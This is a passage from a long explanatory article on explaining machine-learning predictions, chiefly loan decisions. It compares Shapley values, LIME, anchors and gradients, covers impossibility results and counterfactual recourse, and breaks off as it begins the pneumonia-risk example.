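| What is its share of the gap from an applicant with none of the three (5%)? | 17.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 35 |
| What is its share of the gap from an applicant with only a missed payment (15%)? | 0 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| What is its share of the gap from the average applicant (11.7%)? | 16.4 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 28.3 |

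All four rows are correct. Going by the third row, a bank could truthfully tell this applicant "your missed payment contributed nothing", but that would badly mislead most people, because the bank would have made the loan if the applicant hadn't missed the payment. So the officer should first ask of any attribution whom the applicant is being compared with, because the numbers have no definite meaning if nobody can say.

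The officer also can't subtract a Shapley value from the prediction to find out what would happen without the feature. If the applicant in the second row had low debt, the model would predict 20% and the bank would lend. Subtracting debt's share of 12.5 gives 27.5% instead, and at that score the bank would still refuse.

When features are correlated, the explanation can depend on how the program fills in values for the features that have not been added yet. It can draw them at random from past applicants, but this creates unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the job. It can instead draw them only from applicants who match this one on the features already added, but then a feature the model never uses may get a share of the prediction just because it is correlated with one the model does use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) warns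 that the two methods can produce contradictory explanations, for example in credit scoring, where age, length of tenure and account balance are often highly correlated. Causal versions of Shapley values are meant to resolve this with assumptions about which features affect which.

### Gradients, LIME and anchors

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that feature alone starts to change. Gradients are convenient for neural networks because the training software computes slopes anyway. If M, D and J could take fractional values, the slope for M would be 10 + 15D, or 25 for this applicant, and the slopes for D and J would be 20 and 5. These match the one-at-a-time drops only because the formula is a straight line in each feature.

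When a model's output follows a curve, the slope at one point can misrepresent how much an input matters. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1. The curve has almost levelled off by x = 1, where its slope is 0.034, so the gradient makes the model's only input look nearly irrelevant. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline to the case and multiplies that average by the distance, which gives 0.993 here. In the loan case, with the all-zero baseline, it gives the same 17.5, 12.5 and 5 as the Shapley values.

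LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple formula to the opaque model's behaviour near one case:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a picture.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks the more it differs from the original.
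4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the model's outputs, so that the copies with the most weight count most.
5. Report the coefficients of that formula as the explanation.

LIME chooses the simple model g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the opaque model, π is the weight for closeness, L is the weighted sum of squared differences between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of words.

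The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so the fit can use all of them. If each difference from the applicant divides a row's weight by four, the best formula is −4.6 + 22M + 17D + 5J, which gives 39.4% for this applicant. If all eight rows have equal weight, it is 1.25 + 17.5M + 12.5D + 5J, which gives 36.25%. Somebody has to choose how to weight the rows, and switching between these two weightings changes the figure for the missed payment by 4.5 points.

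An anchor is a rule instead of a list of numbers. It describes a group of cases that includes the applicant and nearly always gets the same decision from the model. "Missed payment and high debt" is an anchor for this refusal. Its precision, the share of matching cases with the same decision, is 100%, because the bank refuses these applicants whatever the value of J. The rule "missed payment" has a lower precision, since the bank lends to people who have missed a payment but have low debt. For this model, an anchor shows the interaction better than any three numbers could. With many features, though, accurate rules may cover very small groups. According to *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026), typical local explanations must cover extremely small regions to be accurate, so auditing them takes a large number of cases.

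### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one showing that a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and the other that it counted against it.

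The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP, gradients and Integrated Gradients. One test used a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally worse on a set of loan applications with 20 features. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know.

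More recent credit models have the same problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them quite differently. Home ownership came first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the two lists doesn't help, because it produces a third ranking that neither method supports.

Much of this disagreement is less alarming than it sounds. A gradient describes how the prediction changes close to the case, while SHAP describes the prediction's distance from a baseline, so the two need not match. Sarpong and Commey suggest confirming that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they fill in absent features, then measuring the computational error in each. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement. This is sensible advice for an analyst,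 but it doesn't help an officer with two conflicting lists work out which question they should have asked.

Disagreement between two runs of the same method is harder to excuse. Calculating exact Shapley values requires evaluating every combination of features, and ten features have 1,024 combinations, so SHAP software often uses samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated the calculation with different background samples of 100 people and kept everything else fixed. In one of their examples, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. For that same prediction, the main factors are the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration in the first run, but savings, the checking account and credit history in the second. An applicant who received only one list would not know that the other existed.

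Retraining can also change how the features rank. If two features carry nearly the same information, one version of a model may rely on the first and an equally good version on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, in this situation, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at the same time.

### What the theorem about guessing proves

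People usually want an attribution in order to work out something else, such as whether the risk would fall if the applicant had a little less debt. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear, can be useless for this. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it gives the features add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect.

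For example, suppose another model uses only one feature, debt as a percentage of income. It predicts a 5% risk for a baseline applicant with no debt and a 40% risk for somebody whose debt is 60% of income. Any complete method must give debt a share of 35 points, however the risk changes between those two levels of debt. If the risk rises steadily with debt, owing slightly less would lower this applicant's risk. If the risk reaches a peak of 50% at a somewhat lower level of debt and is already falling at this applicant's level, owing slightly less would raise it.

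The theorem extends this to many features. It covers any rule that uses only the attribution to distinguish between any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, such as rising and falling. If we add the rule's lowest success rate on any rising model to its lowest on any falling model, the total is at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves. For any behaviour near the applicant and any number, the proof constructs a model that behaves that way and has that number as its attribution. This is possible because the attribution also depends on the model's behaviour far away, at the baseline.

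The theorem needs features that can take many values, a baseline some distance from the case, and a family of models flexible enough that their slope can change between the two. Neural networks generally meet these conditions, but linear models don't, and neither does the loan model with its three yes-or-no features. The theorem describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions are more reliable for models trained on real data. They used ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. From each attribution, they tried to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

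Their alternative is to change a feature, run the model again and see what happens. For the loan model, eight runs reveal everything. For models with ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Those runs would detect more than 90% of the models whose output moves by over 1% when the features shift by 5%, with no false alarms. A computer can easily do that many runs, but the number needed grows very quickly with the number of features.

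### When an explanation rules anything out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution settles one particular question about a model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all about the model's other predictions. They start by representing what the user already knows as the class of models the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a prediction, and its depth is the largest number of questions on any branch.

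The prediction for the applicant narrows the class to the models that give this output for this applicant, and the explanation narrows it further to those that would also receive this explanation. Günther and colleagues then imagine drawing a random sample of other cases. The explanation is informative if, with nonzero probability, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on such a sample than before the explanation. It is uninformative if every pattern possible before the explanation remains possible afterwards, however large the sample.

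An explanation can rule out a few models without narrowing down the predictions for other people. For example, a decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero for this applicant excludes the trees with a step at exactly the applicant's values, but any pattern of predictions for other people remains possible.

They prove the following for data in tables:

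| Explanation | It is uninformative if the model could be | It is informative if the user also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable (smooth) function, even with a limit on its slope, or any polynomial | that both the slope and the rate at which it changes have a limit, or that the polynomial has a bounded degree and bounded coefficients |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each feature | that the model is a tree of at most a given depth |
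| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | that the tree has at most a given depth |
| Counterfactual (a changed input that gets the other decision) | a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | that the tree has at most a given depth, or that the output changes at a limited rate, together with the score of the changed input |

A stronger explanation can make up for not knowing much about the model. An anchor with a precision of exactly 100% is informative even for decision trees of any depth, because every input in the region it describes gets the same decision. A counterfactual is also informative if it comes with a guarantee that no closer input would have changed the decision, but the search programs in use seldom provide that guarantee.

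The argument for SHAP shows why the negative results hold. SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can put each person in a sample into a tiny compartment that contains no such cases, then give these people any predictions without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree with a depth of at most K has no more than 2^K compartments, and once the sample has used them up, the tree is no longer free to do this. Günther and colleagues also prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the unrestricted classes, provided that anchors don't overlap.

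The standard is very low, since an explanation passes if it excludes a single pattern of predictions in a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant. Failing it should therefore worry a loan officer, although passing it means little, as Günther and colleagues stress. However, the framework counts only what the user can exclude with certainty and includes models that no training program would ever produce, whereas loan officers have to act on what is likely. The researchers leave a version with probabilities for later work, but the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that SHAP's failure persists with ordinary training, at least for neural networks and those two tasks.

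An explanation should therefore come with a statement of how complicated the model can be. A supplier can easily report the depth of a tree, but many commercial models add up hundreds of trees, and a sum of shallow trees can behave like one very deep tree. In the loan case, the officer knows that there are only three yes-or-no inputs, so few surprises are possible. The officer can even use the total of the Shapley values, which is 35 with the all-zero baseline, to work out that an applicant with none of the features must score 5%.

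### What attributions are good for, and how to check one

Attributions can reveal that a model relies on inputs that should have no influence. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right for 94% of the test posts. LIME, an attribution method, showed that it relied on words like "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the program was right only 57.3% of the time. The researchers also built a deliberately bad classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 12 suggested snow as the cue before seeing LIME's highlighted pictures, and 25 did afterwards.

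A patient's ID number near the top of a list would be a similar warning, and so would the antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model. None of the impossibility results prevents this use, because the user can check the attribution by removing the suspicious input, running the model again and seeing whether the output changes. But a list without absurd features doesn't mean that the model ignores them, since a feature can have a share of zero and still matter, like the missed payment in the third row of the loan table.

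Anybody who can run the explanation software can check an attribution in four ways:

1. Run the same method several times on the same case. If the top features change, the list is mostly noise. If only the numbers move, the amount of movement shows which differences are too small to mean anything.
2. Run a second method, with the same baseline where it uses one. A conflict means that at least one of them isn't addressing the user's question. Agreement, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out, can't establish that either method is faithful to the model.
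3. Change the baseline to another reasonable one, such as recently approved applicants. If the main reason changes, nobody should present it as "the" reason.
4. Change the top-ranked feature and run the model itself. If the output hardly moves, the attribution is no guide to what the feature does for this applicant.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows why the repeat runs should come first. Patel explained a model's income predictions for 120 people, then replaced their exact ages with a few age bands and explained the predictions again. In all six versions of this change, SHAP's figure for age moved more than it did between repeat runs with nothing changed. LIME's figure did so in only two versions, and without the repeat runs, its movement in the other four would have looked like a real effect. The banding altered the model's decision for fewer than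 6% of people, but in every version, many people whose decision stayed the same had a substantially different SHAP figure for age.

An officer who only receives a printout can't do any of this. Whoever provides the explanation chooses the method, the baseline and the features to display, and Günther and colleagues cite several demonstrations that providers can manipulate explanations to look harmless. The officer should therefore ask for access to the model and the software as well as the list.

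### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it is a mistake to explain black boxes when the stakes are high. In a 2019 article she called on people to use models that a person can read instead. She described post-hoc explanations as "misleading and often wrong", as quoted by Günther and colleagues. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong for some cases. She also argued that when the data consist of meaningful features, careful work usually produces a readable model that is about as accurate as a black box. Her best-known example is a set of three short rules, using age, sex and the number of past offences, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use.

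The usual argument for explaining an opaque model instead of replacing it with a readable one is accuracy. Lundberg and Lee argued in 2017 that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret, and that a method that explains any model lets people keep that accuracy. This is most convincing for scans, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little and nobody has found a short list of rules that works. Replacing the model can also be impractical, since a hospital or a small bank buys its model from a supplier and can't rebuild it. And a readable model doesn't guarantee better scrutiny. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes.

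Mathematical results since 2019 have mostly strengthened Rudin's position. Günther and colleagues proved one version of the conjecture that a model can have useful explanations for every case only if it is already simple. If so, a bank might as well look for a model that its officers can read. But a model whose output changes slowly enough with its inputs for explanations to be informative can still be far too long for anybody to follow.

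Lending decisions use a modest number of meaningful features, so the supplier of an opaque model should have to prove that it predicts better than a readable one. The bank can ask for a readable model trained on the same past loans and compare the two models' records. If the opaque model is hardly better, the bank has little reason to use it. In the invented case, an officer with the formula would see at once that missed payments and debt interact, which none of the lists of three numbers shows.

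## Asking what would have changed the prediction

The loan officer can learn what would have changed the bank's decision from further runs of the model, but not from an attribution. The earlier runs, which changed one feature at a time, already showed that this applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment (15% risk) or with low debt (20%), but not with a longer time in the job (35%). "With low debt, the bank would have lent" is a counterfactual explanation, meaning that it describes a change to the input, usually the smallest one found, that would have led to a different output. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) point out in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that such a statement is always true of the model, because it comes from the model's own output, whereas a method like LIME only approximates the model.

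### The search for the nearest input

In a model with dozens of features, somebody has to search for the change. The usual starting point is a method from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have said yes at £45,000. To find a change like this, a program looks for the input x′ that solves

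min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the applicant's real input, f is the model, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between two inputs. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, the second penalises moving away from the applicant's real input, and λ sets the balance between them. The program starts with a low λ, finds the best x′, and raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, because a search can get stuck on an answer that is better than those close to it but not the best overall.

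The distance needs a common scale for features as different as income and age. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between people's values and the middle value, and adding up the results. A change of £5,000 then counts for little if incomes vary widely. Adding absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the answer easier to read.

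This scale fails for the loan model. Suppose again that one applicant in five has a missed payment, two in five have high debt and three in ten have a new job. The middle value and the median absolute deviation of every feature are then 0, so the program would have to divide by zero. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation in such cases. It is 0.40 for the missed payment and 0.49 for high debt, so removing the missed payment is a change of 1/0.40 = 2.50, and lowering the debt is a change of 1/0.49 = 2.04. With a target of 24%, just under the threshold, changing nothing has the lowest total until λ reaches about 85, after which lowering the debt does. This is for two reasons unrelated to how hard the change would be for this applicant: the resulting risk of 20% is closer to the target than 15% is, and high debt is more common than missed payments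 among the bank's applicants, so removing it counts as a smaller change.

Wachter and his co-authors show how much the distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. They asked what would have to be different for the network to predict an average result. For one Black student, three distances gave three answers:

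| Distance | Earlier grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (The student's real data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences, no scaling | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Plain differences, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

A grade average of 5.3 doesn't exist on the usual four-point scale. Before the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, the program even produced fractional and negative values for it. All three answers change the student's race, which is evidence that the prediction depended on it. But a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged isn't evidence that the feature didn't matter. The final answers for White students didn't change their race, although the same network used race for everyone.

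The smallest change to a photograph that would alter the prediction is often too slight for a person to see. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought counterfactuals could not yet reliably explain predictions about images.

### Several true answers

Six of the eight possible applicants get a loan, so six counterfactuals are true for this one. Four of them change more than necessary, which leaves "no missed payment" and "low debt". An officer who hears only about the debt may never ask about the missed payment, even though removing it lowers the risk further. The officer also won't learn that the new job counts, because it adds five points to everyone's risk but never changes the decision at this threshold, so no smallest counterfactual includes it.

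Whoever picks the counterfactual shapes what the other person believes, without saying anything false. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that businesses may use this power for their own benefit. A bank that sells debt-consolidation loans, for example, would rather give a counterfactual about debt. Counterfactuals of this type also take the model and the threshold as given. The bank's records suggested that borrowers with scores near 40% default about 22% of the time. If the bank corrected its scores to match, this applicant would get the loan without changing anything.

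One remedy is to provide several counterfactuals at once. DiCE, the program that Mothilal and colleagues wrote, searches for a whole set and minimises

average failure to reach the wanted decision + λ₁ × average distance from the applicant − λ₂ × det(K)

The last term rewards variety among the counterfactuals. K is a matrix with an entry of 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For a set of two, the determinant of K is 1 − s², where s is the entry for the pair. The determinant is 0 if the two counterfactuals are identical and grows as they move apart.

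The reward for diversity can add a needless change to a suggestion, as the loan case shows. DiCE counts a changed yes-or-no feature as 1, averages over the features, and sets λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. The two simple counterfactuals differ from each other in two features out of three, so s is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 and the determinant is 0.64. Each is 1/3 away from the applicant. If all approvals count as equally good, the total is 0.5 × 1/3 − 0.64 = −0.47. Pairing "no missed payment" with "low debt and a longer time in the job" gives −0.50, and the lower total is preferred. The applicant would therefore be told about a longer time in the job, which makes no difference to the decision, only because it makes the two suggestions less alike.

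Real data produce stranger suggestions. For a single 22-year-old woman with a predicted income of at most $50,000, one suggestion for getting a higher prediction was to be a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Mothilal and his co-authors think these suggestions can still help expose bias in a model. Users who want advice can have DiCE hold some features constant or limit their range. Researchers still commonly compare other methods with DiCE, as in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

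### Changes that a person can make

Recourse means steps that a person can take to get a better decision in future. A counterfactual gives the inputs that would have led to a better decision, but not the steps for reaching them. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that uses income and length of employment. Someone who raises their income by moving to a better-paid job also resets their length of employment, and may be refused again. Someone who waits for a pay rise in their current job improves both features, so they need a smaller rise than the counterfactual gave. Predicting side effects like these takes causal knowledge that the prediction model doesn't supply.

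The applicant in the loan case can't undo a missed payment, but the missed-payment feature covers only the past year. If they keep the job and miss no more payments, within a year M and J will both be 0 and the risk will be 10%, even with the same debt. Paying off the debt would get them the loan sooner, with a risk of 20%. The better choice depends on how urgently they need the money and whether they can pay off the debt, and the distance formula includes neither.

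Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people want the nearest change. They showed 20 online workers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two ways to win approval. One was nearer by the standard measure, and the other was nearer once the researchers had weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. People chose the first about 64% of the time and the second about 36%, so the researchers' weights matched people's choices less often than using no weights. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrow less. In a second study, with 41 people, the researchers estimated each person's own weights and the largest changes that person would accept, and could then predict 84% of choices. None of these people was applying for a real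 loan, but the results suggest that a bank should ask applicants what they can change before it gives advice.

### When the model changes

Following the advice takes time, and the model may change before the person finishes. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes an applicant who saves up as recommended but is refused again because the lender has retrained its model in the meantime. The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to retraining because it lies only just past the model's decision boundary.

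Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often counterfactuals still work after a model changes, using four datasets and 1,000 altered models for each. They retrained some models on new or resampled data, changed the design of others, and in some cases only slightly adjusted the internal numbers. On the home-credit dataset, an average of 52% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method still worked across all the kinds of change. Yet the models' ordinary decisions barely changed, with no kind of change reversing more than 5% of them on average across the four datasets.

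The most robust method, RobX, moves a counterfactual towards a real favourable case until small disturbances no longer affect the output. Nearly all its counterfactuals survived, but on the credit data they were more than twice as far from the applicant. Distance doesn't fully explain survival, because another method found even nearer counterfactuals than Wachter's on the credit data and 95% of them survived, although only 59% did on a breast cancer dataset. A supplier that calls its counterfactuals robust should therefore say which changes it tested them against.

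Suppose that, in the loan case, retraining adds five percentage points to everyone's risk. An applicant who has paid off the debt now has a 25% risk, so the bank refuses the loan. An applicant who still has the same debt and has been in their job for less than a year, but whose missed payment is over a year old, has a 20% risk and gets the loan. An officer who gives advice should therefore include how far below the threshold each option would bring the applicant's risk. The bank could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

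### Nearest or plausible

Another way to avoid odd suggestions is to allow only plausible counterfactuals, such as ones that match a case in the training data. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, expected people to learn more from these than from the nearest ones. They built an online game in which players fed plants to a herd of aliens, and the herd grew or shrank according to a hidden model. After every second round, players saw what would have worked better. Half saw the nearest counterfactual and half saw one from the training data.

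Of 100 players, 74 passed the checks on attention and data quality. In the last two of the 12 rounds, players shown the nearest counterfactuals had clearly larger herds than the other group. The two groups rated the explanations about equally, and neither was better at naming the plants that mattered. But the players had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so no suggestion could have seemed absurd to them. The result might not hold for a loan officer, who knows a good deal about borrowers.

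A supplier's technical scores can't settle whether a counterfactual is a good explanation either. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Only one of seven standard measures was related to the ratings overall, with a correlation of 0.31. That measure compares how close the changed case is to other cases in its new class and to cases outside it. Correlations were below 0.1 for the measures of how many features change and by how much. People liked small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity.

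Decision-makers may not use counterfactuals. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) gave invented cases to eight sitting American judges who worked with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants' risk of missing court or being arrested again. After making a decision, each judge saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have altered the tool's recommendation. At first, the judges thought these changes had really happened. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them because their job was to judge the actual defendant. No judge changed a decision, and coaching didn't get them to use the counterfactuals.

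The judges had a point, but they overlooked that this information can show when a case was a close call for the tool. If one fewer conviction would have changed the recommendation, a judge has reason to give it less weight.

### What-if questions that the user asks

The judges received answers to questions they hadn't asked. To generate a counterfactual, a program fixes the output and searches for an input that would produce it. With a what-if question, the user chooses the input and sees how the output changes, so the user decides what to test. Asking a what-if question requires access to the model, or a colleague who can run it, but no knowledge of how it works.

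*DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) describes a program that searches for changes that would have altered a prediction. Users can limit the search and test rules about whole groups. For example, a doctor who suspects that a body mass index below 30 almost guarantees a prediction of no diabetes can have the program look for exceptions.

For a single case, a short routine is enough:

1. Run the model on the unchanged case. Check that the inputs match the file and that the output is the one already received.
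2. Choose a feature that should matter. Write down the expected direction and rough size of the effect, then change the feature and run the model.
3. Do the same with a feature that should not matter.
4. Do the same with a value at the edge of the plausible, such as the highest income among past borrowers.
5. Follow up any surprise by changing two features together.

The expected answer has to come first because almost any output looks reasonable once one has seen it.

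The loan officer might expect a clean payment record to lower the predicted risk by about 10 points. It lowers the risk by 25, which is a reason to change the debt as well and reveal the interaction between the two. The officer might also test the new job, which should not matter because the applicant's last employer closed and they quickly found other work. Removing it lowers the risk by 5 points, so the model penalises the new job, but not by enough to affect the decision. The most extreme plausible case here is an applicant with none of the three features, whose predicted risk is 5%. If a model used income, a steep rise in risk at the highest incomes would suggest that the training data included too few people who earn that much.

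A surprising answer doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because the officer's expectation may be wrong instead. If a feature that should matter has no effect, the model may be getting the same information from a related feature, so the officer should change both. Several expected answers don't prove that the model is good either, because each covers only one input and, as the work on uninformative explanations showed, may reveal little about the model's other predictions.

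### Challenging a decision

The applicant may want to show that the refusal was wrong instead of adapting to it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that this requires different information from recourse, and that people have been too quick to assume that counterfactuals provide both. They distinguish three purposes:

- Justification concerns whether anyone should be using the model at all. It depends on the model's overall reliability and fairness, and experts have to establish it, because laypeople can't.
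- Recourse looks ahead to the next decision. It takes the refusal as sound and assumes that both sides are cooperating.
- Contestability looks back at a decision already made. In their definition, it means giving the decision subject information that can support a demand to revoke that decision.

The last of these is adversarial, because an institution may not want its errors found. Huang and Grote require evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision. For simplicity, they assume that no human had the final say.

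The first kind of failure Huang and Grote discuss is discrimination. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers turned him down after personality tests. For his complaint to hold, the counterfactual "with a better test result, he would have got an interview" must be true. He must also show that his illness caused the result and that it had little bearing on his work. He had reports from past jobs to support the second point. A counterfactual that changes only a candidate's race can be enough by itself to show discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that it should count even if a smaller change would also have altered the outcome, since any measure of the smallest change is open to dispute.

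Recourse advice will rarely include a counterfactual that changes a forbidden feature, such as race or sex, because nobody can act on it. Testing these features one at a time can also miss the model's reliance on them. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with the same record. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten.

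In the second kind of case, a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated his risk as low if he ate meat. This makes sense for most vegans, who may lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Someone would need to know about vegan diets, anaemia and thalassaemia to spot the flaw from the counterfactual.

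Errors in the data are the third kind. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover this from a counterfactual only if it happened to mention that ratio and a limit she already meets. It would be far simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask if it is right.

For example, suppose the missed payment in the loan case was the bank's own mistake. If the bank says only that it would have lent had the applicant's debt been low, the applicant may pay off the debt and never learn of the mistake. A list of the three inputs would reveal it, and running the model again with M set to 0 would show that the mistake decided the outcome.

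Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm could then test both the personality result and his race, instead of receiving a true but useless counterfactual about a PhD. This makes it harder for an institution to pick only the counterfactuals that suit it, and lets people use what they know about their own lives. The limit is needed because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

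People may not know what to ask, just as a patient with a headache may not know which recent changes in their life are relevant. Huang and Grote therefore want institutions to publish the features that matter most on average, and to provide case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge. They leave open whether people should test their most likely suspicion first or ask about several different kinds of feature. They also concede that the scheme would be expensive, could expose trade secrets, and might help well-off people game the model. They leave the question of how much cost is tolerable to later work.

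The proposal is sensible but untested, and the right number of questions depends on the model. Seven questions would reveal every output of the loan model but might miss the problem in a model with hundreds of features. Checking the record doesn't use up a question, so an applicant should do that first and save one question to find out whether correcting an error would change the decision.

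## Asking whether the model's reasons are causes in the world

When the loan officer changed the debt entry from 1 to 0 and ran the model again, the predicted risk fell from 40% to 20%. The applicant still owed exactly as much as before. The run showed how the model uses the entry, but it is easy to slip from there to the belief that debt makes people default, or that paying off this debt would make this applicant a safer borrower. These are separate questions:

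- What caused the model's output? The inputs and the formula did, and anyone who can run the model can test how.
- What causes the outcome? High debt may lead people to default, or an unsteady income may lead to both.
- What would happen if somebody acted? The applicant could pay off the debt, or the bank could offer a smaller loan, and each might change the chance of default by a different amount.

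A model can predict well without any causal knowledge, because training uses every input that correlates with the outcome, whatever the reason. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, cite an example from philosophy. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, even though anyone who knows the sun's position can calculate either from the other.

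### Observing a value and setting it

A causal graph is a drawing with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl used such graphs to distinguish observing that a variable X equals x from setting X to x, which he writes do(X = x). Setting a variable removes the arrows that point to it, because its usual causes no longer determine its value.

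Suppose half of another bank's borrowers have an unsteady income. Of these, 80% have high debt, compared with 20% of the others. Borrowers with a steady income default 5% of the time if their debt is low and 10% if it is high. For those with an unsteady income, the figures are 25% and 30%. Four in five borrowers with high debt have an unsteady income, so 26% of the high-debt group default, compared with 9% of the low-debt group. This 17-point gap is the right one for predicting who will default. But if the bank could give everyone high debt, 20% would default, and if it could give everyone low debt, 15% would, so debt itself accounts for only 5 of the 17 points.

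The calculation behind the last two rates is

P(default | do(D = d)) = Σ P(default | D = d, C = c) × P(C = c)

where C is the common cause, here the type of income, and the sum runs over its values. The observed rates weight the same terms by P(C = c | D = d), the mix of incomes among people who actually have that level of debt. The formula is safe only if C covers every common cause of debt and default and debt doesn't affect C. A bank that never recorded its borrowers' type of income would see the 17 points and couldn't work out the 5.

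### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical example, a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method based on a weighted sum of the features.

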